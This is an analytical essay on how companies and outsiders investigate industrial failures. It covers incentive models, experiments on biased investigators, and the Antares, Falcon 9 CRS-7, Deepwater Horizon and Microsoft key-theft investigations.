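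Suppose a pipeline leaks in a remote field and only the operator knows. The penalty for concealing a leak is $10 million, and the regulator has a 20 percent chance of discovering this one. Silence therefore costs the operator $2 million on average. The operator will report the leak if the penalty for reporting is $1.5 million, but not if it is $3 million. If the chance of detection falls to 5 percent, silence costs only $500,000 on average, and the operator won't report even if the penalty for reporting is $1.5 million.

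A lower penalty for companies that confess doesn't have to make them careless. If the regulator sets the reporting penalty at exactly $2 million, a leak costs the operator $2 million on average whether it reports or not, so it has the same reason to prevent leaks as before. The regulator saves the cost of tracing leaks that companies report, but it has to keep looking for the others or the threat of being caught disappears. Reporting also replaces an uncertain penalty with a known one, so a company that dislikes risk might accept a reporting penalty slightly above $2 million.

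In practice, the penalty for reporting a problem includes all its consequences, such as lawsuits, bad publicity and extra inspections. Braithwaite described how the drug company SmithKline found contaminants in two of its nasal sprays in 1979, told the FDA and recalled 1.2 million bottles. Its executives said they were discouraged when the FDA's press release gave the impression that the agency had discovered the problem and forced the recall. When a regulator takes the credit, other companies become a little less likely to report their own problems. The FAA tries to encourage companies to share information openly by keeping its investigations of rule violations separate from mishap investigations where it can.

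The chance of detection varies widely among the three industries. It is close to 100 percent when a rocket explodes or a large pipeline ruptures beside a road, but much lower when a pipeline leaks slowly in an empty field or a heart monitor fails while a patient is already dying. The model is therefore of little use for predicting whether launch companies report explosions, but much more useful for small leaks and ambiguous device failures.

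### How deep to dig

Kaplow and Shavell's model ends with the report, but the same reasoning can apply to how thoroughly a company investigates a failure that everyone already knows about. The following illustration uses invented numbers and is not a result from their paper.

Suppose a valve cracks, and the company shuts down its operation and soon identifies the valve as the proximate cause. It can replace the valve and close the case, or it can investigate how a bad valve passed inspection. If it stops at the valve, the chance of a similar failure is 20 percent. If it investigates further and fixes what it finds, the chance falls to 5 percent.

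| Cost of digging deeper | Amount |
|---|---|
| Extra tests and staff time | $2 million |
| Two more months shut down, at $3 million a month | $6 million |
| A 10 percent chance that a court obtains the report and it adds $20 million to damages | $2 million |
| Total | $10 million |

The benefit of digging deeper is 15 percent of what a repeat would cost the company. If a repeat would cost $100 million, the benefit is $15 million and the company should dig deeper. If a repeat would cost $40 million, the benefit is only $6 million and the company should stop at the valve. The company breaks even when a repeat would cost about $67 million.

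Now suppose a repeat would cost the company $40 million and do $60 million of harm to other people. Digging deeper is then worth $15 million in total but only $6 million to the company, so a company that counts only its own costs will stop too early. It can stop at the cracked valve without hiding anything, because the valve did crack.

The regulator can change this calculation by threatening to reject a shallow report. The company then has to weigh the chance of rejection, just as it weighs the chance of detection in the reporting model. In the $40 million case, digging deeper leaves the company $4 million worse off. A 50 percent chance of a rejection that causes $9 million in further delay would add an expected $4.5 million to the cost of a shallow report, making it cheaper to dig deeper.

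Letting a company resume operations early has a less certain effect. It makes a thorough investigation more attractive by removing the $6 million cost of delay, which lowers the break-even point from $67 million to about $27 million. But the regulator can then no longer threaten the company with delay, and we can't tell from theory alone which effect is larger.

Coglianese and Lazer gave another reason for a company not to look too hard. In their example, a company has a 10 percent chance of finding an improvement worth $1 million, so a search is worth $100,000 on average. If there is also a 10 percent chance that the search uncovers something that benefits only the public, and the regulator then forces the company to spend $2 million on it, the search loses $100,000 on average, even before counting the cost of the search itself. The company therefore won't search.

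The same could happen after a failure. A company that finds a bad valve has to replace the valve, but one that finds its inspections don't work may have to recheck everything those inspectors approved. Requiring companies to fix whatever they find is sensible, but it makes some findings expensive.

A company may also worry about who will read the report. When the FDA required drug-testing laboratories to set up internal quality units in 1978, the industry argued that the units would be less frank if the agency could read their findings. According to Braithwaite, the FDA accepted this and agreed not to request those findings in routine inspections, although a court could still demand them. In February 2026, however, the FDA opened medical device makers' internal audits to its inspectors.

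Secrecy encourages candor inside the company but leaves outsiders unable to check whether the company acted on what it learned. Braithwaite suggested a compromise in which internal reports would stay private as long as managers followed their recommendations. A similar rule for failure investigations could let a company keep its working papers private if it told the regulator about every recommendation it rejected.

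### What the incentives predict

These arguments lead to several predictions that evidence can support or contradict:

- Companies will under-report incidents that outsiders are unlikely to discover. The gap between company reports and an independent record, such as hospital files, should be wide for ambiguous events and narrow for explosions.
- Companies will blame parts, suppliers and individual workers more often than management. These causes are usually cheaper to fix and less damaging in court, and a supplier may end up paying. A high count of such findings wouldn't prove the point, because a cracked part is also easier to find than a bad management practice. The test is still a comparison with outsiders on the same failures.
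- Companies will investigate better when they bear the cost of a repeat. A launch company that loses its own rocket should do more careful work than a company whose failures mostly hurt other people, and statistical studies of later failures can help to test this.
- Reports will become more guarded as more outsiders can read them. This is difficult to test because the frank version, if there is one, stays private. Braithwaite concluded from research on drug companies that they keep one kind of record to establish who was at fault and another to obscure it from outsiders.

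The predictions can hold without anyone lying, if an investigator stops early or a lawyer softens a sentence. Evidence that companies rarely falsify reports would therefore not refute them.

### Reputation, customers and insurers

Industry representatives and others told GAO that launch companies have market incentives to investigate credibly, because they want to keep their customers' confidence, protect their sales and avoid trouble in financial markets. In the valve example, these pressures raise the cost of a repeat failure. If losing customers adds $30 million to the company's $40 million cost, the total passes the break-even point and the company investigates further without help from a regulator.

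Pressure from customers should work when they can see a failure, know whose fault it was and buy from someone else. Launch customers can usually see a failure and know who was at fault, but they can switch only if another rocket is available. Coglianese and Lazer pointed out that food companies have strong reasons to avoid making people ill, but the incentive weakens because investigators struggle to trace contamination to a particular plant. Harm from medical devices is often hard to trace too. Oil shippers may know exactly which pipeline broke but have no other way to move their oil.

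Concern for reputation can also discourage candor. Customers rarely see the full investigation, so convincingly blaming a supplier might protect a company's reputation just as well as reforming its own management would. The company has more reason to be candid when a customer has engineers who can demand the full report before signing the next contract.

Insurers have expertise that ordinary customers lack, but they look mainly at the losses they cover. The FAA requires launch companies to show they can pay for likely damage to third parties and government property, and most do so by buying insurance. An executive at a space insurer told GAO that the insurer looks closely at safety zones and at how a company would terminate a flight, especially for new rockets. These checks should help keep debris away from people, but they do less to encourage the company to find out why an engine failed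 over the ocean.

Launch companies and their customers and contractors also have to waive claims against one another, so a launch company doesn't have to worry that its report will help a satellite's owner sue it for the loss. But the waiver makes a repeat failure cheaper for the company, so the waiver's overall effect on the quality of investigations is unclear.

Another objection to the predictions is that they treat a company as a single person adding up costs. Braithwaite found that inspection groups in drug companies often won arguments against executives who wanted to put profits first, partly because the inspectors' careers depended on finding problems. It also mattered who could overrule the inspectors. A marketing manager with impatient customers might want to release a batch of drugs that narrowly failed its tests, while the company's president had little to gain from one batch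 and a lot to lose if it injured someone.

An investigation team that reports to the top of the company should therefore do better than one that reports to the managers of the failed program. Some launch companies already separate investigators from program managers. But Braithwaite conceded that no arrangement could guarantee independence, because managers can always cut a group's budget, refuse its travel requests or give it worse offices. A company with good incentives may also still lack the skill to investigate well. Newer launch companies often have the greatest need to reassure their customers, but a space insurer told GAO that there are always questions about whether they investigate rigorously enough, because they lack experience.

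## Experiments on investigators with a stake or a prior belief

An investigator may wrongly blame a failure on a worker's carelessness out of interest, because the finding brings them a fee, a future contract or less conflict at work. They may also do so out of expectation, because of what they already believed about the people and equipment involved. The two call for different remedies. A regulator can change who pays the investigator, but that won't help if an honest investigator made up their mind before looking at the evidence.

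Real cases rarely show whether a stake or a prior belief biased an investigator. For example, lawyers may slant an expert's opinion by hiring the expert, or they may hire an expert who already agrees with them. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* makes the point that studies of court cases can reveal biased experts but can't explain why they are biased. An experiment can separate the two causes because the researcher decides who gets the stake or the belief.

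### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on investigators with a stake comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which in 1996 began to require highly polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. A private firm visited each factory three times a year to measure its air and water pollution. The factory chose and paid the firm. On paper, audit teams had to meet technical standards and renew their certification every two years, and the state could decertify a firm that filed false reports.

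Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement in 2009 and 2010. They randomly chose 233 of 473 factories for the reform, assigned each of these an auditor at random, and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a common pool. Engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

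The other 240 factories kept choosing and paying their own auditors. They paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the sample, cost about 40,000. So some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements they reported.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of these ordinary factories, without warning the auditors. For suspended particles in boiler smoke, auditors had reported 7 percent of factories over the legal limit, while the colleges found 59 percent over it. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of ordinary audit readings falsely showed compliance.

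The reform cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at factories in the reform. The improvement therefore did not come simply from attracting more honest firms. These firms evidently knew how to measure pollution, and did so when they were paid to and their readings might be checked.

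Pollution at the reformed factories was also lower, by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings typically vary), in a separate survey about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small enough to be chance. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This is probably because accurate reports changed what factories did only where the regulator was likely to act on them. The regulator rarely threatened to close a factory or cut off its power for slightly exceeding the limit, but it did so more than 70 percent of the time when a reading was over ten times the limit.

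The average reduction comes partly from a few control factories with extreme readings. When the researchers capped the highest half percent of readings, the estimate fell to 0.14. But they had good reason to think the extreme readings were real, since those factories had records of violations.

A bigger limitation is that Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show which change mattered most. Reported pollution at the reformed factories jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began. That suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomize its timing. They argued that the changes depended on one another. Without repeat readings, an auditor could take the higher fee and still sell the factory a good report, and auditors would still win customers by being known as lenient if they were not randomly assigned.

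Commissioned investigators in pipeline cases probably face the same pressures, because PHMSA's veto over the operator's choice of firm looks more like Gujarat's old certification rule than like the reform.

### Experts who thought they had a side

An auditor who invents a reading knows it is false, but professionals may also slant judgments they believe are sincere. Daniel Murrie, a psychologist at the University of Virginia, and his colleagues tested this in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013).

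In an experiment described in Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, researchers offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training in two tools for assessing how dangerous an offender is. In return, the experts would come back to score case files for $100 each. When 108 of them returned three weeks later, they met a lawyer who said a large legal case was under way. The lawyer told half of the experts that he or she worked for the prosecution and the other half that he or she worked for the defense, and encouraged each group for about 15 minutes. There was no legal case, and everyone scored the same three files.

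The experts who thought they worked for the prosecution gave higher risk scores. On the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, in which a clinician rates an offender's traits, the gap averaged about three points. The largest effect was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, that means the average prosecution expert scored an offender higher than about 80 percent of the defense experts did. The researchers also compared each prosecution expert with each defense expert. The prosecution score was more than six points higher in 29 percent of the pairs. Ordinary scoring error should produce a gap that large in fewer than 3 percent.

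The gap was smaller on the other tool, the Static-99, which leaves less to the clinician's judgment. This compares only two tools, but if findings are generally more slanted when they depend more on judgment, a finding about which weld cracked should be harder to slant than one about why nobody had inspected it.

This experiment doesn't separate interest from expectation very well. The experts earned the same fee whatever scores they gave, but they may have hoped for more work, and the lawyer's talk may also have shaped what they expected to find in the files. Either way, the flat fee did not keep them neutral.

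The participants did not notice their own bias. When the researchers later sent them their scores, public employees thought private practitioners were at risk of bias, and older experts suspected younger ones. Murrie told Pacific Standard that "everybody thought it was somebody who was unlike them." An investigator's sincere assurance of objectivity is therefore weak evidence, and so is a company's assurance about its investigators.

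Newer experiments have had mixed results. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, report that one team produced this kind of bias by giving participants letters from opposing sides, but a second team using the same letters could not. In their own experiment, they told each of 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany, at random, that the defense, the alleged victim's lawyers or the court had hired them. They then gave everyone the same ambiguous file on suspected child sexual abuse.

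Participants working for the victim's side rated the allegation's credibility at about 27 out of 100 on average, compared with 20 for those working for the defense. The difference was in the expected direction but could have been chance (p = 0.06). The two groups also differed in which evidence they called most important, with those hired by the defense giving more weight to evidence against the allegation. That difference was only slightly clearer (p = 0.047). The researchers wanted at least 206 participants but could not find enough qualified people, so they may have missed a modest effect.

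The German study's weaker result may be due to its less realistic setup. Murrie's experts met a lawyer in person and believed their work would affect real offenders' futures, while the German participants read a letter in an online survey that took about half an hour. German courts also require experts to rule out other explanations before calling an allegation credible, which may have made the participants skeptical regardless of who had hired them. I think the effect is real but not as reliably large as the 2013 experiment suggests.

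Duflo and colleagues cite Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, who suggested in 2002 that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when they are deeply involved in their clients' interests. If so, no change in payment would help. The Gujarat results count against this as a general rule, since the same firms became much more truthful under different incentives. But those auditors had been misreporting numbers they could have measured, and better incentives might do less for someone who is trying to be fair and failing.

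### Investigators who know the worker's record

A prior belief is easier to study on its own, because a researcher can give people a belief without giving them a stake. The psychologist Carla MacLean has done this with workplace accidents. In *Investigating Industrial Investigators*, MacLean (2010) first surveyed professional investigators, who said they typically know the people and equipment involved in an accident and that this mostly helps them.

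In the experiment that followed, about 150 undergraduates investigated a fictional accident involving a worker and a tire. Each first read a report that either the worker or the tire had a history of being unsafe. They then all read the same summary of the accident, which implicated the worker and the tire about equally. Finally, they divided the blame by percentage.

The students who had read about an unsafe worker assigned 58 percent of the cause to the worker and 32 percent to the tire. Those who had read about an unsafe tire assigned 48 percent to the tire and 43 percent to the worker. The history shifted the blame in both cases, but more when it concerned the worker. MacLean attributes this difference to people's general tendency to blame human error, which a bad report about the worker strengthened and a bad report about the tire weakened.

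Background knowledge is useful when it tells an investigator where to look. A worker who has often been careless probably is more likely to have caused the next accident, and an engineer who ignored a valve's history of cracking would be a poor investigator. But the students also received two new pieces of evidence, one suggesting that the worker was at fault and one suggesting that the tire was. On average they rated both as supporting their original conclusion and became more confident, which means they were treating evidence against their theory as evidence for it.

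MacLean ran a similar experiment with professional investigators and found that prior knowledge biased them too, although they made more sophisticated decisions than the students.

Professionals may be even more prone than other people to blame the worker for an accident. MacLean and Itiel Dror, in *Measuring base-rate bias error in workplace safety investigators* (2023), gave professionals and undergraduates a balanced account of an accident and asked them to assign the cause. Both groups blamed the worker too much. When the researchers combined their results with two earlier studies that used the same account, the bias towards blaming the worker was 0.97 standard deviations for professionals and 0.32 for the others. The professionals believed that they had been objective. Experience may have taught them to blame workers, or people who become investigators may differ from the average student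 in other ways.

These findings complicate the theoretical prediction that companies will blame individual workers more than management because it costs them less, since people with nothing at stake also over-blame workers. A company report that blames a technician could reflect the company's interest, its investigators' habits of thought, or real carelessness by the technician. Comparing the company's conclusions with those of outsiders only partly solves this, because outsiders may have the same habits and both could wrongly blame the technician.

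### Training, charts and other methods

A better method might correct for investigators' expectations. MacLean's 2010 experiments included a short lesson about tunnel vision, the tendency to look for evidence that fits a theory and overlook the rest. The lesson helped students who had read about an unsafe worker. By the end of the exercise, they no longer blamed the worker significantly more than the tire. But students who had read about an unsafe tire overcorrected and blamed the worker more. They seem to have adjusted for the bias they had noticed but not for their general readiness to blame a person. MacLean concluded that the lesson effectively reduced bias, which seems right for the most obvious kind.

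Companies often use a cause analysis chart, a checklist on which investigators mark the substandard actions and conditions that contributed to an accident. MacLean and Don Read tested one in *An illusion of objectivity in workplace investigation* (2019). Professionals and undergraduates read that a worker had an unsafe history, that the equipment had one, or neither. They then searched a database of evidence and recorded the causes on either the chart or an open-ended form.

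Participants who used the chart identified the causes less accurately and blamed the worker more, and the professionals among them looked at fewer pieces of evidence. Neither the chart nor the open form removed the effect of the safety history. Managers might reasonably want a chart because it makes different investigators' reports easier to compare and perhaps more consistent, but that consistency is of little use if the chart nudges everyone towards the same wrong answer.

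Other methods have done little better. MacLean and Schael, in *Investigating Workplace Investigators*, asked professionals and students to separate facts from opinions in a witness statement, before or after judging the likely causes of the event. Separating them first made participants better at telling the two apart but did not change their judgments about cause. Otzipka and Volbert tested the analysis of competing hypotheses, a method from intelligence analysis. The user lists every explanation in a table, marks whether each piece of evidence fits each one, and favors the explanation with the least evidence against it. The method had no significant effect on credibility ratings or the choice of evidence.

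These exercises give little reason to think that a formal method removes bias by itself, though they were short, and a method might help more in a months-long investigation where the team can gather more evidence. The FAA can therefore learn from the method in a launch company's mishap plan what steps the company will take, but not much about whether the people taking them will be fair.

### What carries over to engineers inside a company

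None of these experiments randomized who investigated a real accident, so applying them to a company's own engineers takes some judgment. Woodcock, Drury and colleagues (2005), in *Using simulated investigations for accident investigation studies*, pointed out that earlier studies of bias were unlike real investigations, in which investigators must decide what information to collect as well as how to interpret it. They developed simulated investigations to deal with this, and the searchable database in the 2019 chart experiment also helps. But participants in these studies still work from evidence that someone else has prepared, and can't send a part to a laboratory.

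The findings on expectation probably apply best to company investigations. Engineers investigating their own company's failure know the hardware and often the people, just as the professionals in MacLean's survey did. An engineer who believes that a design is sound, perhaps because they worked on it, may read ambiguous data as a sign that someone installed it badly. A launch company that keeps staff from the failed program off the investigation should reduce this problem, although colleagues elsewhere in the company may share their confidence in its designs.

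The findings on investigators with a stake apply less directly to company employees. An employee depends on the company more than a Gujarat auditor depended on any one factory, since the auditor had other customers. But the factory had little reason to want an accurate reading, while a company that has just lost a rocket usually wants to know why. That motive weakens when, as in the valve example, outsiders would suffer most of the harm from a repeat failure.

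The remedy from Gujarat is harder to apply to company investigations than the problem is to find there. It worked partly because someone could go back to the same factory and measure the same pollutant again. A regulator could check physical findings in a similar way, for example by sending part of a broken pipe to a second laboratory without telling the first. To check why managers skipped a test, the closest it could come would be to have a second team interview the same people, who would by then have had time to settle on a story.

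In court, an expert for the prosecution usually faces an expert for the defense, and a judge or jury hears both. When a company investigates itself, nobody has the job of arguing for a different cause unless the regulator takes it on. The slant in a company's report could therefore be smaller than the slant in the forensic experiments and still do more damage, because there is less to correct it.

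The missing experiment would be possible with pipeline accidents. PHMSA could randomly pick half of the serious accidents in which it would normally order a root cause failure analysis. For those, it would assign the outside firm itself and pay from a common pool funded by all operators. Researchers could then compare how often investigators blamed management in each group, and later how often the same operators had similar failures. It would take years to collect enough cases, and operators would probably object to paying for investigators they hadn't chosen. The experiment would be much harder to run with rockets, because there are too few launch failures to compare.

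## The same failure investigated by the company and by outsiders

Nobody has randomly assigned investigators to real accidents, but companies and outsiders have sometimes investigated the same one. Because the failure is the same, any difference between their reports must come from the investigators, their evidence or the question they set out to answer. In the four cases here, the two sides usually agreed about what broke. They disagreed more about why it broke, and the outsiders put more of the responsibility on the company's decisions.

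### The Antares engine

On October 28, 2014, an Antares rocket carrying $51 million of NASA cargo to the International Space Station lost thrust 15 seconds after liftoff and fell back near its launch pad. Orbital, which built and launched the rocket, led the investigation. NASA had a voting member on Orbital's investigation board and also set up its own review team.

Both teams concluded that a pump feeding liquid oxygen to one of the two main engines had exploded after its rotating parts rubbed against stationary ones. The engines were Soviet designs from the early 1970s that a supplier, Aerojet Rocketdyne, had modified. On Antares they ran at higher power than their original designers had planned.

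Orbital named one "highly probable" root cause, a machining defect from the engine's manufacture. According to SpaceNews (2015), which obtained the summary that Orbital sent to the FAA, Orbital considered debris in the engine a possible but unlikely cause and did not address whether the design was robust enough. NASA's team could not settle on a single cause. Its *Orb–3 Accident Investigation Report* (2015) concluded that the defect, debris or a fragile design could have destroyed the pump, alone or in combination.

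The physical evidence doesn't clearly favor any of these. Investigators found a similar defect in an engine that had failed on a test stand in May 2014, which supports Orbital's explanation. But they also found one in an engine that had survived extensive ground tests in 1998, although wear might have caused that one. The wreckage contained particles of titanium and silica, but the pump lacked the damage that a lot of debris would have caused. NASA's analyses showed that the pump's design made the loads on its bearings hard to manage, and nobody had put the engine through a full test program for the conditions it would face on Antares. NASA declined to name a single cause, which seems more accurate than Orbital's confidence in one.

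Orbital's preferred cause was also convenient for the company, since it placed the fault in a part that someone else had made 40 years earlier. Aerojet, which had supplied the engines, suggested that debris had contributed, which could have meant the fault lay with Orbital's rocket or the way its staff handled the engine. In September 2015 Aerojet agreed to pay Orbital $50 million to end the dispute. The settlement doesn't show who was right, because both companies may have only wanted to avoid a lawsuit.

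Orbital replaced the remaining engines with a different Russian model instead of screening them for the defect it had diagnosed. This also removed the questionable design. NASA's reviewers recommended broader changes, including a thorough test program for the new engine. They found that Orbital and Aerojet had known too little about the old engine's design and its history of failures.

NASA's team also criticized NASA, finding that the agency's launch assessments could give "a false sense of security." NASA engineers had put the chance of losing this mission at 50/50, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Response to SpaceX's June 2015 Launch Failure* (2016), while the space station program had rated the engine risk as low. Orbital's investigators had little reason to examine how its customer assessed risk.

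### The Falcon 9 strut

On June 28, 2015, a SpaceX Falcon 9 broke up just over two minutes into another cargo flight, CRS-7, destroying $118 million of NASA cargo. SpaceX's investigation team had 12 voting members, 11 from SpaceX and one from the FAA, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Wants Better Mishap Investigation Policy for Commercial Cargo Launches*. The employee responsible for the launch led the team, and Defense Daily reported that only the 11 SpaceX members signed the final report.

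Three weeks after the accident, SpaceX published a preliminary explanation that a strut inside the upper stage's oxygen tank had broken, causing a helium leak that overpressurized and burst the stage. SpaceX's *CRS-7 Investigation Update* (2015) reported that the strut was certified to hold 10,000 pounds but had failed at 2,000. The company's final report named a material defect in the bolt at the end of the strut as the most probable cause.

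NASA's reviewers tried hard to find a different explanation. They built their own timeline from the flight data, which covered less than a second between the first sign of trouble and the loss of the rocket. They also considered two alternatives in which a leak warmed the liquid oxygen until it erupted. They ruled out the first by calculation and the second by building a test rig and running it for two weeks, which showed that the leak transferred too little heat. They could explain all but 9 of the 115 unusual readings, and they agreed with SpaceX that a helium bottle had probably broken loose and ruptured the tank after its strut failed.

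Of these cases, this one gives the strongest confirmation of a company's account, because NASA's team tested rival theories instead of just checking SpaceX's reasoning. It also shows that a team made up almost entirely of the company's own employees can correctly identify what broke.

NASA's *SpaceX CRS-7 Accident Investigation Report* (2018) disagreed with SpaceX about the bolt. It accepted that a material defect was credible but considered manufacturing damage, faulty installation or accidental damage equally credible. It also found that SpaceX had made a design error by using an industrial-grade casting, instead of an aerospace-grade one, to carry a critical load in extreme cold. SpaceX had not adequately screened or tested the part and had disregarded the manufacturer's advice to leave a fourfold margin of safety.

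SpaceX attributed the failure mainly to a supplier, and NASA attributed it to SpaceX, but the two accounts are compatible. A defective strut may have caused the break, and SpaceX's engineering allowed that break to destroy the rocket. SpaceX had flown several thousand of these struts before one broke, which suggests this one was defective. By SpaceX's preliminary figures, it broke at a fifth of its rated strength, so even a fourfold margin might not have prevented the failure. Testing each part would probably have been a better safeguard, and SpaceX was responsible for deciding whether to do that.

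NASA's review was not a full root cause investigation either. The NASA Office of Inspector General found that the team had focused on technical matters and made no recommendations about how NASA managed the program. The office also found that SpaceX's corrective actions included organizational changes, even though SpaceX's report named no organizational causes. As with Antares, the company seems to have fixed more than it admitted to.

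The FAA let SpaceX fly again in December 2015 without having received NASA's final report. It had access to meetings of NASA's team, so it may have known about the design error. But its procedures did not require it to wait for NASA's conclusions.

### Deepwater Horizon

Several companies could share the blame for the Deepwater Horizon disaster. On April 20, 2010, oil and gas from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico reached the drilling rig and exploded, killing 11 workers. BP was in charge of the well, Transocean owned the rig and employed most of its crew, and Halliburton had supplied the cement that was supposed to seal the well.

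BP published its *Deepwater Horizon Accident Investigation Report* that September. Its investigators described a chain of eight failures, none of which would have caused the disaster alone. Among them, the cement didn't hold, rig workers and BP supervisors misread a pressure test, the crew noticed the rising oil and gas too late, and the blowout preventer, a set of valves on the seabed, failed to shut the well. BP accepted a share of the blame for the pressure test. But most of the eight failures involved work or equipment for which Halliburton or Transocean was at least partly responsible, and BP's investigators wrote much less about why its own managers had made earlier decisions.

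Transocean's *Macondo Well Incident* (2011), by contrast, mainly blamed a series of decisions about the well's design and construction, most of them BP's. It concluded that the blowout preventer had been in working order but that the force of the flow had overwhelmed it.

President Obama appointed a National Commission, which published *Deep Water* in January 2011. It found serious mistakes by all three companies and traced most of them to poor management. It listed decisions, many of them BP's, that had saved time while adding risk, and it criticized the government's oversight of offshore drilling. Both companies had therefore left out causes that the commission considered central, including their own management.

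BP had an obvious interest in blaming its contractor, Halliburton, but it was right about the cement. Its investigators had argued that Halliburton's nitrogen-foamed cement was unstable, though they had tested only a substitute. The commission asked Chevron to repeat the work with materials from Halliburton, and Chevron's laboratory could not produce a stable foam.

In 2014 a federal judge who had heard evidence from all sides assigned 67 percent of the fault to BP, 30 percent to Transocean and 3 percent to Halliburton. Halliburton's share was small even though its cement was probably unstable. BP had identified a real cause, but the judge held BP mainly responsible because it went ahead without making sure the well was sealed. A company's report can be accurate in every sentence and still mislead readers about who was responsible.

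### Microsoft's stolen key

In these three cases, the companies mostly got the proximate cause right. Microsoft published one that it couldn't support.

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government read email belonging to 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. They had obtained one of Microsoft's signing keys, which its systems use to confirm that a user has logged in. The key dated from 2016 and should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a software flaw let it open business and government mailboxes too. The State Department discovered the intrusion and alerted Microsoft.

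That September, Microsoft announced in *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) that it had completed its technical investigation. According to the company, a system crashed in April 2021 and a software fault left the key in the crash dump, a snapshot of the computer's memory. Staff then moved the snapshot to a less protected network, where the hackers probably took it using an engineer's account. Microsoft had no logs of the theft but called this the most probable explanation. It listed several faults and said it had corrected each one.

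The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of federal officials and private experts convened by the Department of Homeland Security, then spent seven months on the case. Its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) reports that Microsoft had never found a crash dump containing the key. Microsoft realized soon after publishing its post that it was inaccurate, and told the board so in November 2023. It corrected the post only on March 12, 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about its plans. When the board finished its review, Microsoft still didn't know how the hackers had obtained the key.

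Microsoft may have made an honest mistake in publishing a theory as a finding. Leaving it uncorrected for months is harder to excuse, especially since the company looked better if the case seemed solved. Microsoft still considers a version of the theory its leading hypothesis, so the explanation may turn out to be roughly right.

The board accepted Microsoft's explanation of why a consumer key could open business mailboxes, but it also asked why a key from 2016 still worked in 2023. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021. It had been replacing consumer keys by hand but stopped that year after the process contributed to a major outage. It had no alert for aging keys. Microsoft's September post doesn't mention any of this, even though retiring the key on schedule would have made it useless to the hackers, however they got it.

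The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It based this partly on security controls that other cloud providers had and Microsoft lacked. Comparing companies is a better test than looking for weaknesses at one that has just failed, since nearly every company has some. But the board learned about those controls by interviewing the providers, which included Microsoft's competitors Amazon, Google and Oracle.

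The board also depended on Microsoft for much of its technical evidence, and the companies it interviewed took part voluntarily. Like the board, the National Commission on Deepwater Horizon had no subpoena power. Both bodies could publish conclusions that the companies disliked, but neither had all the powers of an independent investigator such as the NTSB.

### Where each side put the responsibility

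| Failure | Cause the company emphasized | Who that made responsible | What outsiders added | Who that made responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antares, 2014 | Machining defect in the engine | The original manufacturer | Fragile design, debris, inadequate testing | Orbital, its engine supplier and partly NASA |
| CRS-7, 2015 | Material defect in a strut | The supplier | An unsuitable part that SpaceX had not tested properly | SpaceX's engineering |
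| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | BP: eight linked failures. Transocean: BP's well decisions | Several companies, in different proportions | Poor management and weak government oversight | All three companies and the regulator |
| Microsoft, 2023 | A crash dump that probably leaked the key, and software faults | Software and individual engineers | No system for retiring old keys, weak security culture | Microsoft's management |

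In all four cases, the company's account put less weight on its own management than the outsiders' account did. This fits the theoretical prediction that companies will prefer causes that are less damaging to them, but some of the pattern could come from how these cases came to be investigated a second time.

### Outsiders investigate the worst cases

Most failures never get a second investigation. The two rocket failures did because NASA lost cargo in them, and a president created the National Commission to investigate a single disaster. The Cyber Safety Review Board completed only three reviews in its first two years.

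A disaster usually involves several things going wrong at once, so outsiders have more to find beyond the broken part. It also brings bigger lawsuits, which give the company's lawyers more reason to edit the report. Both would make the gap between the company's findings and the outsiders' wider than after an ordinary failure, such as a small rocket missing its orbit. But a company that expects outsiders to check its work may be more careful, which would narrow the gap. The widening effect is probably stronger, but nobody has measured either.

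Publicity can also exaggerate the disagreements. When NASA released its CRS-7 summary in 2018, SpaceNews reported that a design flaw, rather than a manufacturing defect, had probably started the chain of events. NASA's reviewers had been more cautious, calling the design error a credible cause without ruling out a material defect. Investigations that agree on almost everything are less newsworthy, so people probably remember the pairs that conflict.

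### Broader findings are not always truer

Outside investigators often start with a wider question. NASA's rules define a root cause as an organizational factor, so a team that follows them will keep looking until it finds one or runs out of data. SpaceX's FAA license also required it to investigate, but in 2015 the regulations did not yet require launch companies to look for root causes. Some of the difference between the reports therefore comes from different instructions and isn't evidence of bias.

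Organizational faults are also easy to find after a failure. An investigator who knows that a strut broke will naturally see the decision not to test struts as a mistake, though the same decision looked fine on every earlier flight. To show that the decision mattered, the investigator would need to compare the company with others that made the same choice and didn't fail. The Cyber Safety Review Board tried this, but the other outsiders mostly didn't.

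The National Commission argued that poor risk management was widespread in offshore drilling. If so, that can't fully explain why this well blew out and others didn't. The finding may still be more useful than a narrow one, since regulators can act on it across the whole industry. But a broad finding can be useful without much evidence that it is accurate.

The best reason to trust the outsiders in these cases is that they could point to specific facts the company had left out. SpaceX had disregarded the strut manufacturer's advice, and Microsoft had stopped replacing its keys. By contrast, "inadequate security culture" is a judgment on which reasonable people could differ. The Antares case is weaker, because NASA's reviewers had no clear proof that either the design or debris had caused the explosion. They showed that Orbital couldn't be so sure the defect was the cause.

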